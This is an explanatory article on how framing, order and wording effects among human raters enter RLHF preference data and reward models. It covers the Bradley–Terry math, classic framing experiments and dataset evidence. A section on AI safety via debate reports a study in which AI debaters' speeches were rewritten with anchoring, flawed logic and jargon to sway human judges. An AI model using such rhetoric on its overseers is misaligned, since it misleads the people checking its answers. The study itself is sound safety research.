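# How human raters' framing biases pass through preference data into reward models

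## How human preferences become a reward model, and what a framing effect is

Developers usually build a large language model in two stages. First they train it to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Then, in post-training, they adjust it so that people find its responses useful and acceptable. Nobody can write a formula for much of what people want from a response, such as clarity or tact, so developers ask people to compare responses and train the model on their choices. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who compare the responses are called raters (many papers say annotators or labelers).

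Psychologists and survey researchers have known for decades that people's choices depend partly on how a question is asked. Reordering the options, or replacing a verb with its near opposite, can change the answers even when the substance of the question stays the same. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by presentation alone. Raters also answer questions, so framing effects in their answers could enter the preference data and then the reward model.

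### One preference pair, from prompt to tuned model

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example of a preference pair. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and says that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff" and that it is basically just physics. A rater picks A. The preference pair consists of the prompt, the two responses and a label recording the rater's choice.

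*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preferences for InstructGPT, an early model trained with a reward model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test and gave them detailed instructions. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs, and the dataset covered some 33,000 prompts. Other teams ask raters how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that force raters to favor one response, but developers commonly reduce these grades to a binary label before training. "Chosen" therefore means only that a rater preferred a response to the one it was compared with, and both could be wrong.

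According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it, and the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models was not publicly known.

To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the scores can take any value, positive or negative, which suits a neural network. For responses A and B to the same prompt:

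P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives the second form. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to both leaves the probability unchanged. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater will prefer A. If A scores one point above B, the model's predicted chance of a rater choosing A is σ(1), or about 73%.

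The reward model that produces these scores is usually a language model with a different last layer, one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training runs through the preference pairs and computes, for each one:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the same gap of 1, the loss is −log(0.731), or 0.313, if the rater chose A, and 1.313 if the rater chose B. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.693 either way. Training changes the network's parameters to lower the average loss. Each pair pushes on the scores in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the response the rater didn't choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so less likely choices move the scores more. If this one pair had a hundred independent labels and 73 were for A, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1. Developers rarely collect so many labels on one pair,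 so the network has to generalize from one pair to others with similar text.

The next step is to train the model that people will use, called the policy. In the InstructGPT work, it started as a copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on responses that the contractors had written. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy toward responses that score higher. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage, so the raters influenced it through the reward model's scores.

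Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. It scores a response by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a constant. It then trains the policy to minimize the same Bradley–Terry loss, so it makes the same assumptions about what a rater's choice means.

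### Four classic experiments

In the best-known framing experiment, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain program was chosen by 72% of the students. A second group of 155 students read the same story, but with the programs described by how many people would die. Under the first program, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain program, although the outcomes were the same in both versions. Tversky and Kahneman also saw the reversal among university faculty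 and physicians.

Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, set here by the word "saved" or "die", and that each further unit counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 lives then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Losing 600 lives feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-thirds chance of losing 600 looks better than losing 400 for certain.

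An answer that changes with the framing is sometimes plainly a mistake. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people faced two money decisions side by side, and 73% chose a combination that was strictly worse than one that only 3% chose. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and showed the two combinations to a different group of 86 people, all of them chose the better one. The disease problem can't be settled this way, because neither description is the correct one.

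A decade earlier, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, kept the options the same and changed the kind of answer they asked for. Each pair of bets had nearly equal expected value, but one offered a high chance of a modest win and the other a lower chance of a large win. In their first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair and then, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A person who simply values one bet more should favor it in both answers. Yet 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

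To check whether carelessness explained the reversals, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with 14 students, who received individual instruction, answered in three rounds and played for real money. Six students still reversed every time they chose the safer bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also worked out what random error would look like. If choices and prices were both error-prone reports of a single underlying preference, the closest fit to the data would make the two possible mismatches equally common. In the first experiment, students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. With real money, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%. Both differences are too large for random error to explain.

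The more likely cause is that the two tasks draw attention to different things. When people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, usually too little. They have no such starting point when choosing between bets, and can compare them feature by feature. One student explained that the price of a bet had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something."

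A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how the pattern could make someone lose points. A student chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but finally asked 550 for the riskier one. An experimenter could sell this student the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet that the student preferred, and buy that back for 400. The student would then have neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trade. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about this trading game, and two insisted that their original answers were how they felt.

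The order in which options appear is a cruder influence. In a field experiment published in 1977, two psychologists posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, and a companion study with 378 people and four different nightgowns showed a similar preference for items on the right. No shopper gave position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it had mattered when asked directly. The sample was small, and the psychologists found the effect by accident while trying to test the influence of smell. They were not certain why it occurred; perhaps shoppers look from left to right and wait until the end to decide. They also conceded that some people may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish. Still, asking people whether position swayed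 them is a poor way to find out.

The standard example of a wording effect comes from opinion polling. In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment that randomly split a sample of Americans in two. One half was asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and 75% said it should not. The other half was asked whether it should forbid them, and 54% said it should. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested the same verbs in the 1970s and reported their experiments in a 1981 book on survey questions. In *Forbid Or Allow?*, Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, gives two possible reasons for the gap. "Forbid" is a harsh word, while "allow" can suggest approval as well as permission. And people with no strong opinion may endorse neither verb, which counts as permission under the "forbid" question and as prohibition under the "allow" question. *Forbid/Allow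 Asymmetry in Persuasion* cites another proposal from earlier survey research, that people want more reasons before they agree to a ban than before they withhold permission.

### How large the effects are

Later work gives stronger evidence that these effects exist than it gives for any one estimate of their size. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports an extended replication in Las Vegas, outside the student laboratory. Even in the original experiments, the rate of reversals depended on the procedure. Students reversed their preferences less often when they named the most they would pay for a bet than when they named a selling price.

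The record for "forbid" and "allow" is longer, and its results are uneven. Frankovic reports that in New Zealand in 1989, 13% of people agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that it should forbid them, an 18-point difference in support for the same freedom. In an American survey that year, 19% would forbid marriages between black and white people and 32% would not allow them. When the same survey asked about a speech by an admitted communist, the gap was only one point, with 34% who would forbid it and 35% who would not allow it. Frankovic calls double-digit gaps the exception and adds that effects can fade. Two descriptions of what the Iraq war had achieved drew different answers early in the war and nearly the same answers later. Effects may also differ between populations. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and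 colleagues, 2022) attributes one wording effect to cultural values.

So the 50-point shift in the disease problem and the four-to-one preference for the right-most stockings are poor guides to how large an effect to expect from an ordinary question. The options in the disease problem were unusually evenly balanced, and the stockings were identical.

### Constructed preferences

In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on the betting experiments, offered a general explanation for why a description or a verb matters so much. He argued that people often have no finished ranking in their heads. They build a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, and the question helps determine which ones do. This is called a constructed preference, and it need not be arbitrary. The student who picks the safer bet really does care about the odds, and also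 about the size of the prize when naming a price.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF labels often do not reflect genuine preferences. They distinguish preferences that vary with context from non-attitudes, which are answers people give only because a reply is expected, when they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's responses to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own responses at another time. If a rater picks response A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can defensibly record a weak preference for A and train on it, whereas a non-attitude contains no preference to record. They treat variation that follows the order or surface wording of the question as a further problem,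 which a model should not learn.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable answers when one response is clearly better, as is surely true of the sky-is-blue pair. They worry about ambiguous or value-laden comparisons, such as whether an answer to a political question is neutral.

### The assumption in the training loss

RLHF takes its model of preferences from economics. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert traces the practice of fitting a single score to preferences back to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that one number per outcome can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy certain consistency conditions. Lambert thinks that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, partly because preferences depend on context and framing. Rafailov and colleagues state the working assumption that a hidden reward function generates the raters' choices.

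The Bradley–Terry model allows for error in raters' choices. At a gap of 1, it predicts that 27% of choices will go to the lower-scoring response, and some versions add a rationality parameter that sets how closely choices follow the scores. Two raters choosing independently at that gap would agree about 61% of the time, so the 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues measured among their contractors does not contradict the model. That agreement is not evidence against framing effects either, because a frame that pushes every rater the same way can raise agreement.

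The score r depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the order on the screen, the wording of the instructions or the type of answer requested. The loss treats each choice as a noisy reading of a score that stays the same however the developer asks the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested much the same idea, a single preference plus random error, in their experiments with bets, and it did not fit their results.

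Rugg's poll shows how this changes the fitted gap. Suppose we treat "no speeches against democracy" and "speeches permitted" as two responses and fit a Bradley–Terry gap to the answers. The "allow" question, where 75% opposed the speeches, gives a gap of 1.10 in favor of prohibition. The "forbid" question, where 54% opposed them, gives a gap of 0.16. Both questions compare the same outcomes, and the formula provides no way to tell which gap is the public's preference.

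## Four views of what raters' framing effects do to training

Researchers broadly agree that framing can change raters' choices. They disagree about how much this matters once a reward model has been trained on thousands of choices, and about what developers should do. One view is that the effects average out. A second is that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before training on them. A third is that the learner should model the bias and discount it, and a fourth is that developers should change how they ask raters for preferences. Researchers can support more than one of these views. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, has co-written papers on checking labels, modeling bias and redesigning questions.

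### Noise that averages out

Suppose raters favor whichever response is on the right by 0.5 on the reward model's scale. If response A's true score is one point above B's, raters will choose A 82% of the time when it is on the right and 62% of the time when it is on the left. If the developer places responses at random, raters will choose A 72% of the time on average, compared with 73% if position had no effect. The fitted gap between the two scores falls from 1 to about 0.94, so A still ranks above B.

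Careless mistakes work out much the same way. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a label as passing on the true preference with probability w and reversing it otherwise. If p is the chance that the true preference favors A, then:

P(label favors A) = w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p)

If p is 73% and raters reverse one label in five at random, about 64% of labels still favor A. As long as raters randomly reverse fewer than half of the labels, the better response keeps its majority, and enough data will show which response is better.

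Experiments with artificial errors support this. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with about 160,000 training pairs, after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on untouched test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, also found reward models fairly robust to random flips, up to a rate that Wu gives as 30–40%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with 25% random corruption scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 0.843 without corruption. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that its predicted scaling trend held when noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels, but suggests that noisy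 labels may require more samples.

Some developers have relied on this reasoning. In a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic's researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. RLHF has at least improved products. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude in which several rounds of training helped the final model.

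The averaging argument works only if raters' errors are unrelated to the content of the responses. Placing responses in random order makes position errors unrelated to content, but raters may all read the same instructions. If the wording of those instructions always makes the more cautious response seem 0.5 better, a true gap of 1 in its favor becomes a fitted gap of 1.5. More data would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

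Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu swapped labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the training signal nearly disappeared, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Framing effects probably also occur mostly on pairs with small gaps, so random flips may understate the damage. Accuracy is also a relatively insensitive measure of that damage. When Wu corrupted 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses fell by half, while accuracy changed much less. Training a policy directly on the labels may be more sensitive to errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that direct preference optimization lost accuracy rapidly as the share of flipped labels rose.

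### Validity before aggregation

Averaging labels recovers a preference only if the raters had one. Ghafouri and colleagues say the usual approach is reasonable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort them. Because these conditions often fail, they propose sorting labels into four types, which include non-attitudes and constructed preferences. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Each pair or trio of scores shows one person's repeated ratings of the same reply.

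| Type | What lies behind the label | Example | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands it | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built from whatever stands out at the time | A noncommittal reply about Kanye West as a role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
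| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, misuse of the scale or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | A reply condemning anyone who leads an insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Train on it and represent disagreement |

To tell the types apart, developers can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of responses or compare a rater's answers to related items. But repetition and rewording can miss differences in how raters interpret a question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and comparisons between groups to find such cases.

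The line between a non-attitude and a constructed preference depends heavily on the researcher's judgment. The swing on "Hello" counts as a non-attitude because the coders couldn't think of a sensible preference behind it. The swing on the Kanye West reply counts as constructed because they could see the reply as either balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, but it matters in practice because they would discard one kind of label and ask again for the other.

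Wu tested how firmly raters hold to their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed the response they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One had picked a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, but after the swap praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other response, which called Lucifer a planet.

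Wu takes this as evidence that the way developers ask shapes the preferences they collect. The experiment's design limits that conclusion, because participants saw only one response on the second page, and some wrote justifications that fit their original choice. Some may have forgotten the other response, or noticed the swap and gone along with it. The result shows that raters are poor at catching a wrong label, but not that a different question would have changed their first choice.

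D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, reach a similar position by treating RLHF as survey research. A survey designer must show that a question measures the intended concept, define the population, and justify how to combine and interpret the answers. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of established standards on all of these. They also describe RLHF as content moderation, because it determines which outputs a model may produce and because developers tell raters in advance what good behavior is. The two descriptions are in tension, because a pollster usually tries not to steer respondents, while a moderation policy is meant to steer the people who apply it.

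Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections to checking validity first. The most practical objection is cost, and they reply that even a small number of repeated items would help. Repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations, at 50 cents each, adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small check of this kind, in which ten participants repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The paper then tests models only on pairs in which raters had originally called one response "much better."

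Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that raters give inconsistent labels because they aren't paying attention. They say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and type of content. They accept that human feedback may matter less as developers turn to synthetic data and to rewards that a computer can verify, but say human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

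They concede more to the objection that existing pipelines are good enough. They argue that errors that vary with the framing may not average out, but they leave open how common such errors are and whether filtering inconsistent labels would produce a better reward model. Someone who thinks the effects average out can therefore accept the whole taxonomy and still doubt that it matters for training.

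### A bias the learner can model

If framing pushes raters in a predictable direction, a developer might be able to subtract the push. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, assume that "people hold true preferences" which cognitive bias can obscure. Their tool is the rationality parameter, β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · (r(A) − r(B)))

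Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. As β approaches zero, the model treats the choice as a coin toss and learns little from it. Most methods use the same β for every choice, but Horter and colleagues lower it for choices that an AI judge flags as likely to reflect bias. *When Human Preferences Flip* instead uses features such as length to estimate the chance that a rater reversed a label.

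*Human irrationality* (2021) goes further and argues that people's irrationality can reveal extra information about what they want, if the learner models it correctly. If a rater with a known bias toward long responses picks a short one, that choice is stronger evidence for the short response than the same choice by a rater indifferent to length.

The bias is hard to model correctly. Changing β can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain program under the "saved" wording, which implies a score gap of 0.94 in its favor, but only 22% chose it under the "die" wording, which implies a gap of −1.27. No positive β can turn one gap into the other. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) similarly found, using simulated feedback, that tuning β is useful but can't always capture systematic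 bias.

A separate term for wording would fit both results. The true gap might be −0.16, with the two wordings shifting it by about 1.1 in opposite directions. It could equally be 0.94, with all the distortion coming from the word "die". Both accounts fit the choices exactly, so the choices can't show which is right. The title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) sums up the general problem. Learning the bias from data is also hard. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found some benefit, but the harm from using a neural network to learn how people plan outweighed it.

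There is also a limit to what a learner can infer from one label. Luo and colleagues consider a learner that knows the true score gap and must decide whether a rater reversed a label, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. The best possible guess is wrong 27% of the time at a gap of 1 and is no better than chance at a gap of zero. The learner is therefore least able to detect reversals in close comparisons, where framing probably has the most influence.

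Ghafouri and colleagues treat this view as the strongest defense of standard practice, since researchers already have models with separate terms for raters and items. They reply that a label with no information about values needs different treatment from one that is informative under a particular framing. They add that inconsistent raters in one dataset leaned toward permissive judgments of harm, which symmetric noise can't explain. The second reply seems weaker to anyone who favors modeling, because a model can include a term for a consistent lean. The first is harder to answer, because the developer still has to work out which kind each label is.

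### Asking differently

Asking raters better questions could make some of this modeling unnecessary. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) study whether the interface, rater training and question wording can lead people to choose the way a learning algorithm assumes. They want to change how people express their preferences without changing what people value. Wu also favors redesign, suggesting that developers ask raters how confident they are, build in consistency checks or have raters state their criteria before choosing.

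Rater training seems to have room for improvement. According to slides for a short course from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026), raters commonly receive instructions as a PDF, get no feedback or chance to ask questions, and start producing data immediately, with quality checks afterward.

But a redesigned question still has a framing of its own, and answers that fit the Bradley–Terry model are easier to learn from but aren't necessarily closer to what people want. If a developer told raters always to choose the longer response, their labels would be extremely consistent and a reward model would learn them easily. Advocates of redesign need a reason other than consistency to prefer the new answers.

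### When a shift is a bias

Researchers can call a shift a bias only if they have an idea of the answer it moved people away from. Horter and colleagues use the example of Linda, whom psychologists describe as a bright former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues test their method on problems like this one, where researchers can identify the better answer, but many comparisons between responses have no such answer.

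What counts as the correct label depends on why the developer asked. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgment can play:

- **Extension:** the rater applies the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time to consider.
- **Evidence:** the rater helps the designers find something out, either a fact or what a community thinks.
- **Authority:** the rater helps decide what the system should do, as a member of a group with the standing to decide.

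Suppose a developer asks raters whether an assistant may tell an off-color joke, and they respond as Americans did to Rugg's question about speeches. When asked whether to forbid the joke, 54% say yes, but when asked whether to allow it, 75% say no. Coyne doesn't discuss this example, but the three roles lead to different judgments about the gap.

If raters are extending the designers' judgment, the designers' own view determines which answers are correct. If the designers find the joke acceptable, both questions produce mistakes, which they can overrule, and the "allow" question produces more. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and screened raters by agreement with their own labels.

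The standard is just as strict when raters' answers are evidence about a fact. A medication dose is correct or incorrect however the developer phrases the question, so if a change in wording changes a rater's answer, one of the two answers is wrong. But when the answers are evidence about a community, both 54% and 75% could accurately report how the public answers two questions. It would be a mistake to present either one as the share of people who object to the joke. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage in such cases, because a majority label doesn't show how divided people are.

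Under the authority role, the question resembles a motion put to a vote. A representative panel that would neither forbid the joke nor allow it hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because it has voted on two different motions. Whoever chose the wording has to defend that choice. Few developers could defend inconsistent answers this way today. Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the designers agree to be bound by their answers, which designers seldom do explicitly.

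An order effect is an error whether the rater is applying company policy, reporting a fact or voting, because a response's place on the screen isn't a reason to choose it. Wording effects are harder to judge, partly because wording can change which of these roles the rater has. Raters can answer "Which best fits company policy?" and "Would most people find this offensive?" differently without being biased, because these are different questions. Coyne suspects that many instructions leave raters to guess which kind of question they are answering. OpenAI asked its raters to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without making clear whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne proposes splitting the work by subject, so that developers might treat labels on tone as extensions of their own judgment and labels on medical accuracy as evidence.

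### Where the views part

Much of the remaining disagreement is empirical. The size of the effects among preference raters matters first, because the averaging view is safest if order and wording change few labels. Which effects a reward model can learn also matters. The model scores only text, so it may learn nothing from a shift in the labels unless the shift correlates with something in the prompt or response. Even then, it might not learn the effect in practice, but a small effect that it does learn might grow when a policy trains against its scores.

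Finding a bias in a finished model doesn't settle these questions, because the bias may come from the model's original training text. The choice between modeling the raters' bias and changing the question they are asked depends on which produces a better model, judged by a standard that fits the role the raters were meant to play.

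## How strongly order, wording and framing sway preference raters

Few researchers have set out to measure framing effects in people who judge AI prompts and responses. Most of the available numbers come from training datasets whose developers didn't deliberately vary the order or wording. In these datasets, a response's place on the screen seems to have a small average effect, while scoring responses and choosing between them often lead to different labels. There is much less evidence on rewording the question, the effect that pollsters know best.

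### Which response comes first

The main figures on position come from two preference datasets that NVIDIA released. For the earlier one, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a data vendor showed each prompt and its two responses to three to five raters. The raters scored each response for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one, with no option to call a tie, and said how much better it was. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments for each task and rounded the result. Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks, Response 1 won 36.5%, and the rest rounded to a tie.

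Combined judgments of "slightly better" account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points in that gap, favoring Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%. If every pair were evenly matched, the overall split would correspond to a push of about 0.13 on the Bradley–Terry scale, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example of raters who favor the right-hand response. If many pairs had a clear winner, the push would have to be larger, because a small push rarely changes the result for those pairs.

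Wang, Bukharin and colleagues give two possible explanations for the preference for Response 2. Stronger models may have filled the second slot more often, which would not be a position effect, or the response that raters read last may have made a stronger impression. Response 2 also got the higher helpfulness score more often (in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1), but either explanation would predict that.

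In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of preferences from more than 6,400 raters. They report average preferences on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better).

| Data | Pairs | Mean preference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 0.065 | 1.719 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 40,476 | −0.003 | 1.950 |
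| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 2.042 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 | 2.056 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 1.923 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 0.042 | 1.700 |

The overall mean is −0.003 because leans in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Labels on code favored Response 1, while labels in the other three groups leaned slightly toward Response 2. The code figure is about six standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Code responses were also the longest, and a tired reader might settle for the first one that seems to work, though this is only a guess. Wang, Zeng and colleagues can't rule out that some of the 17 models that wrote the responses appeared in one position more often than the other.

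*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) avoided that problem because all its responses came from one model, Alpaca-7B. In 500 human comparisons, raters preferred Response 2 in 37.1% and Response 1 in 32%, and rated the rest as ties. The gap is the same size as in HelpSteer2-Preference, but in a sample this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in six.

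Measuring order bias cleanly requires showing raters the same pair in both orders. Suppose response A is better than B by d, and raters lean toward the second slot by b. The log-odds of choosing A are then d + b when A comes second and d − b when it comes first. Half the difference between the two is b, however good the responses are. Repeating pairs would also show how many individual choices depend on order, which an average doesn't show. For instance, the AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) leaned only modestly toward the first slot but kept 64.8% of their verdicts when the order was swapped.

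Votes from public websites could help measure the effect of order if researchers analyzed them by which side of the screen each response appeared on. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 conversations in which people compared two models, but gives no such breakdown. It uses "evaluation order" to mean the number of votes a person has cast in one session. Gemini models did worse in later votes, but the site also passed the previous winner's response to both new models, so the drop may come from the models rather than the voters.

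Position may matter more when people see more options. In August 2009 the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange switched from listing tied answers by age to listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment and found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when positions were random. The preference for the top answer grew with the number of answers on the page. The voters were site visitors judging human-written answers, not paid raters. Still, the result suggests that figures from two-response comparisons may not apply to rankings of four to nine responses, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

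### Speaking order and rhetoric in AI debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found a larger order effect in debate, a proposed method in which two AI models argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. In their study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story, in which one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges earned a bonus for a correct verdict. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

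The first speaker won about 63% of verdicts when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. The truthful side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, and the order never changed within a story. The apparently strong order effect may therefore have arisen because the first speaker had the more convincing case in some stories, and adding more judges wouldn't settle that.

The study's test of rhetoric is better controlled. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known bias, using anchoring on earlier information, flawed logic, jargon or extra length. For each story, they rewrote the truthful side's speeches in some debates and the other side's in others. First speakers won 67% of verdicts when they had the rewritten speeches and 50% when their opponents had them. The average gain from having the rewritten speeches is half that difference, and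 a fitted model estimates it at 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual techniques range from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the rewritten side and moved none away, so 8.6 points is not an estimate for ordinary model writing. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which makes them closer to a content cue, like the length and tone effects in ordinary preference pairs, than to a pure change of presentation.

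People who noticed the rhetoric seemed less affected by it. The 88 judges who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they identified it after giving their verdicts, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be more willing to call it biased.

### Rewording the prompt

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for wording effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The wording of the prompt varied while the question to the rater stayed the same. The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, and kept pairs of prompts whose lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, where 1 is the maximum. This gave them seven pairs and 673 observations from 100 raters. Each observation consists of one rater's scores for both prompts in a pair.

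A threshold of 0.70 is a loose standard for treating two prompts as equivalent. One researcher read the seven pairs and judged that four of them differed in ways that should affect the score. In one of these, the first prompt asks about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the second asks about teenagers. The paper's headline rate of inconsistency, 240 of 673 observations with a gap of at least 15 points, includes all seven pairs, so it counts some gaps that a careful rater should produce.

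The better evidence comes from the 281 observations on the three pairs that the researcher judged equivalent. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these observations and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

| Subject of the two prompts | Raters | Mean harm score, version A | Mean harm score, version B | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
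| Reverse-engineering an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor controls | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

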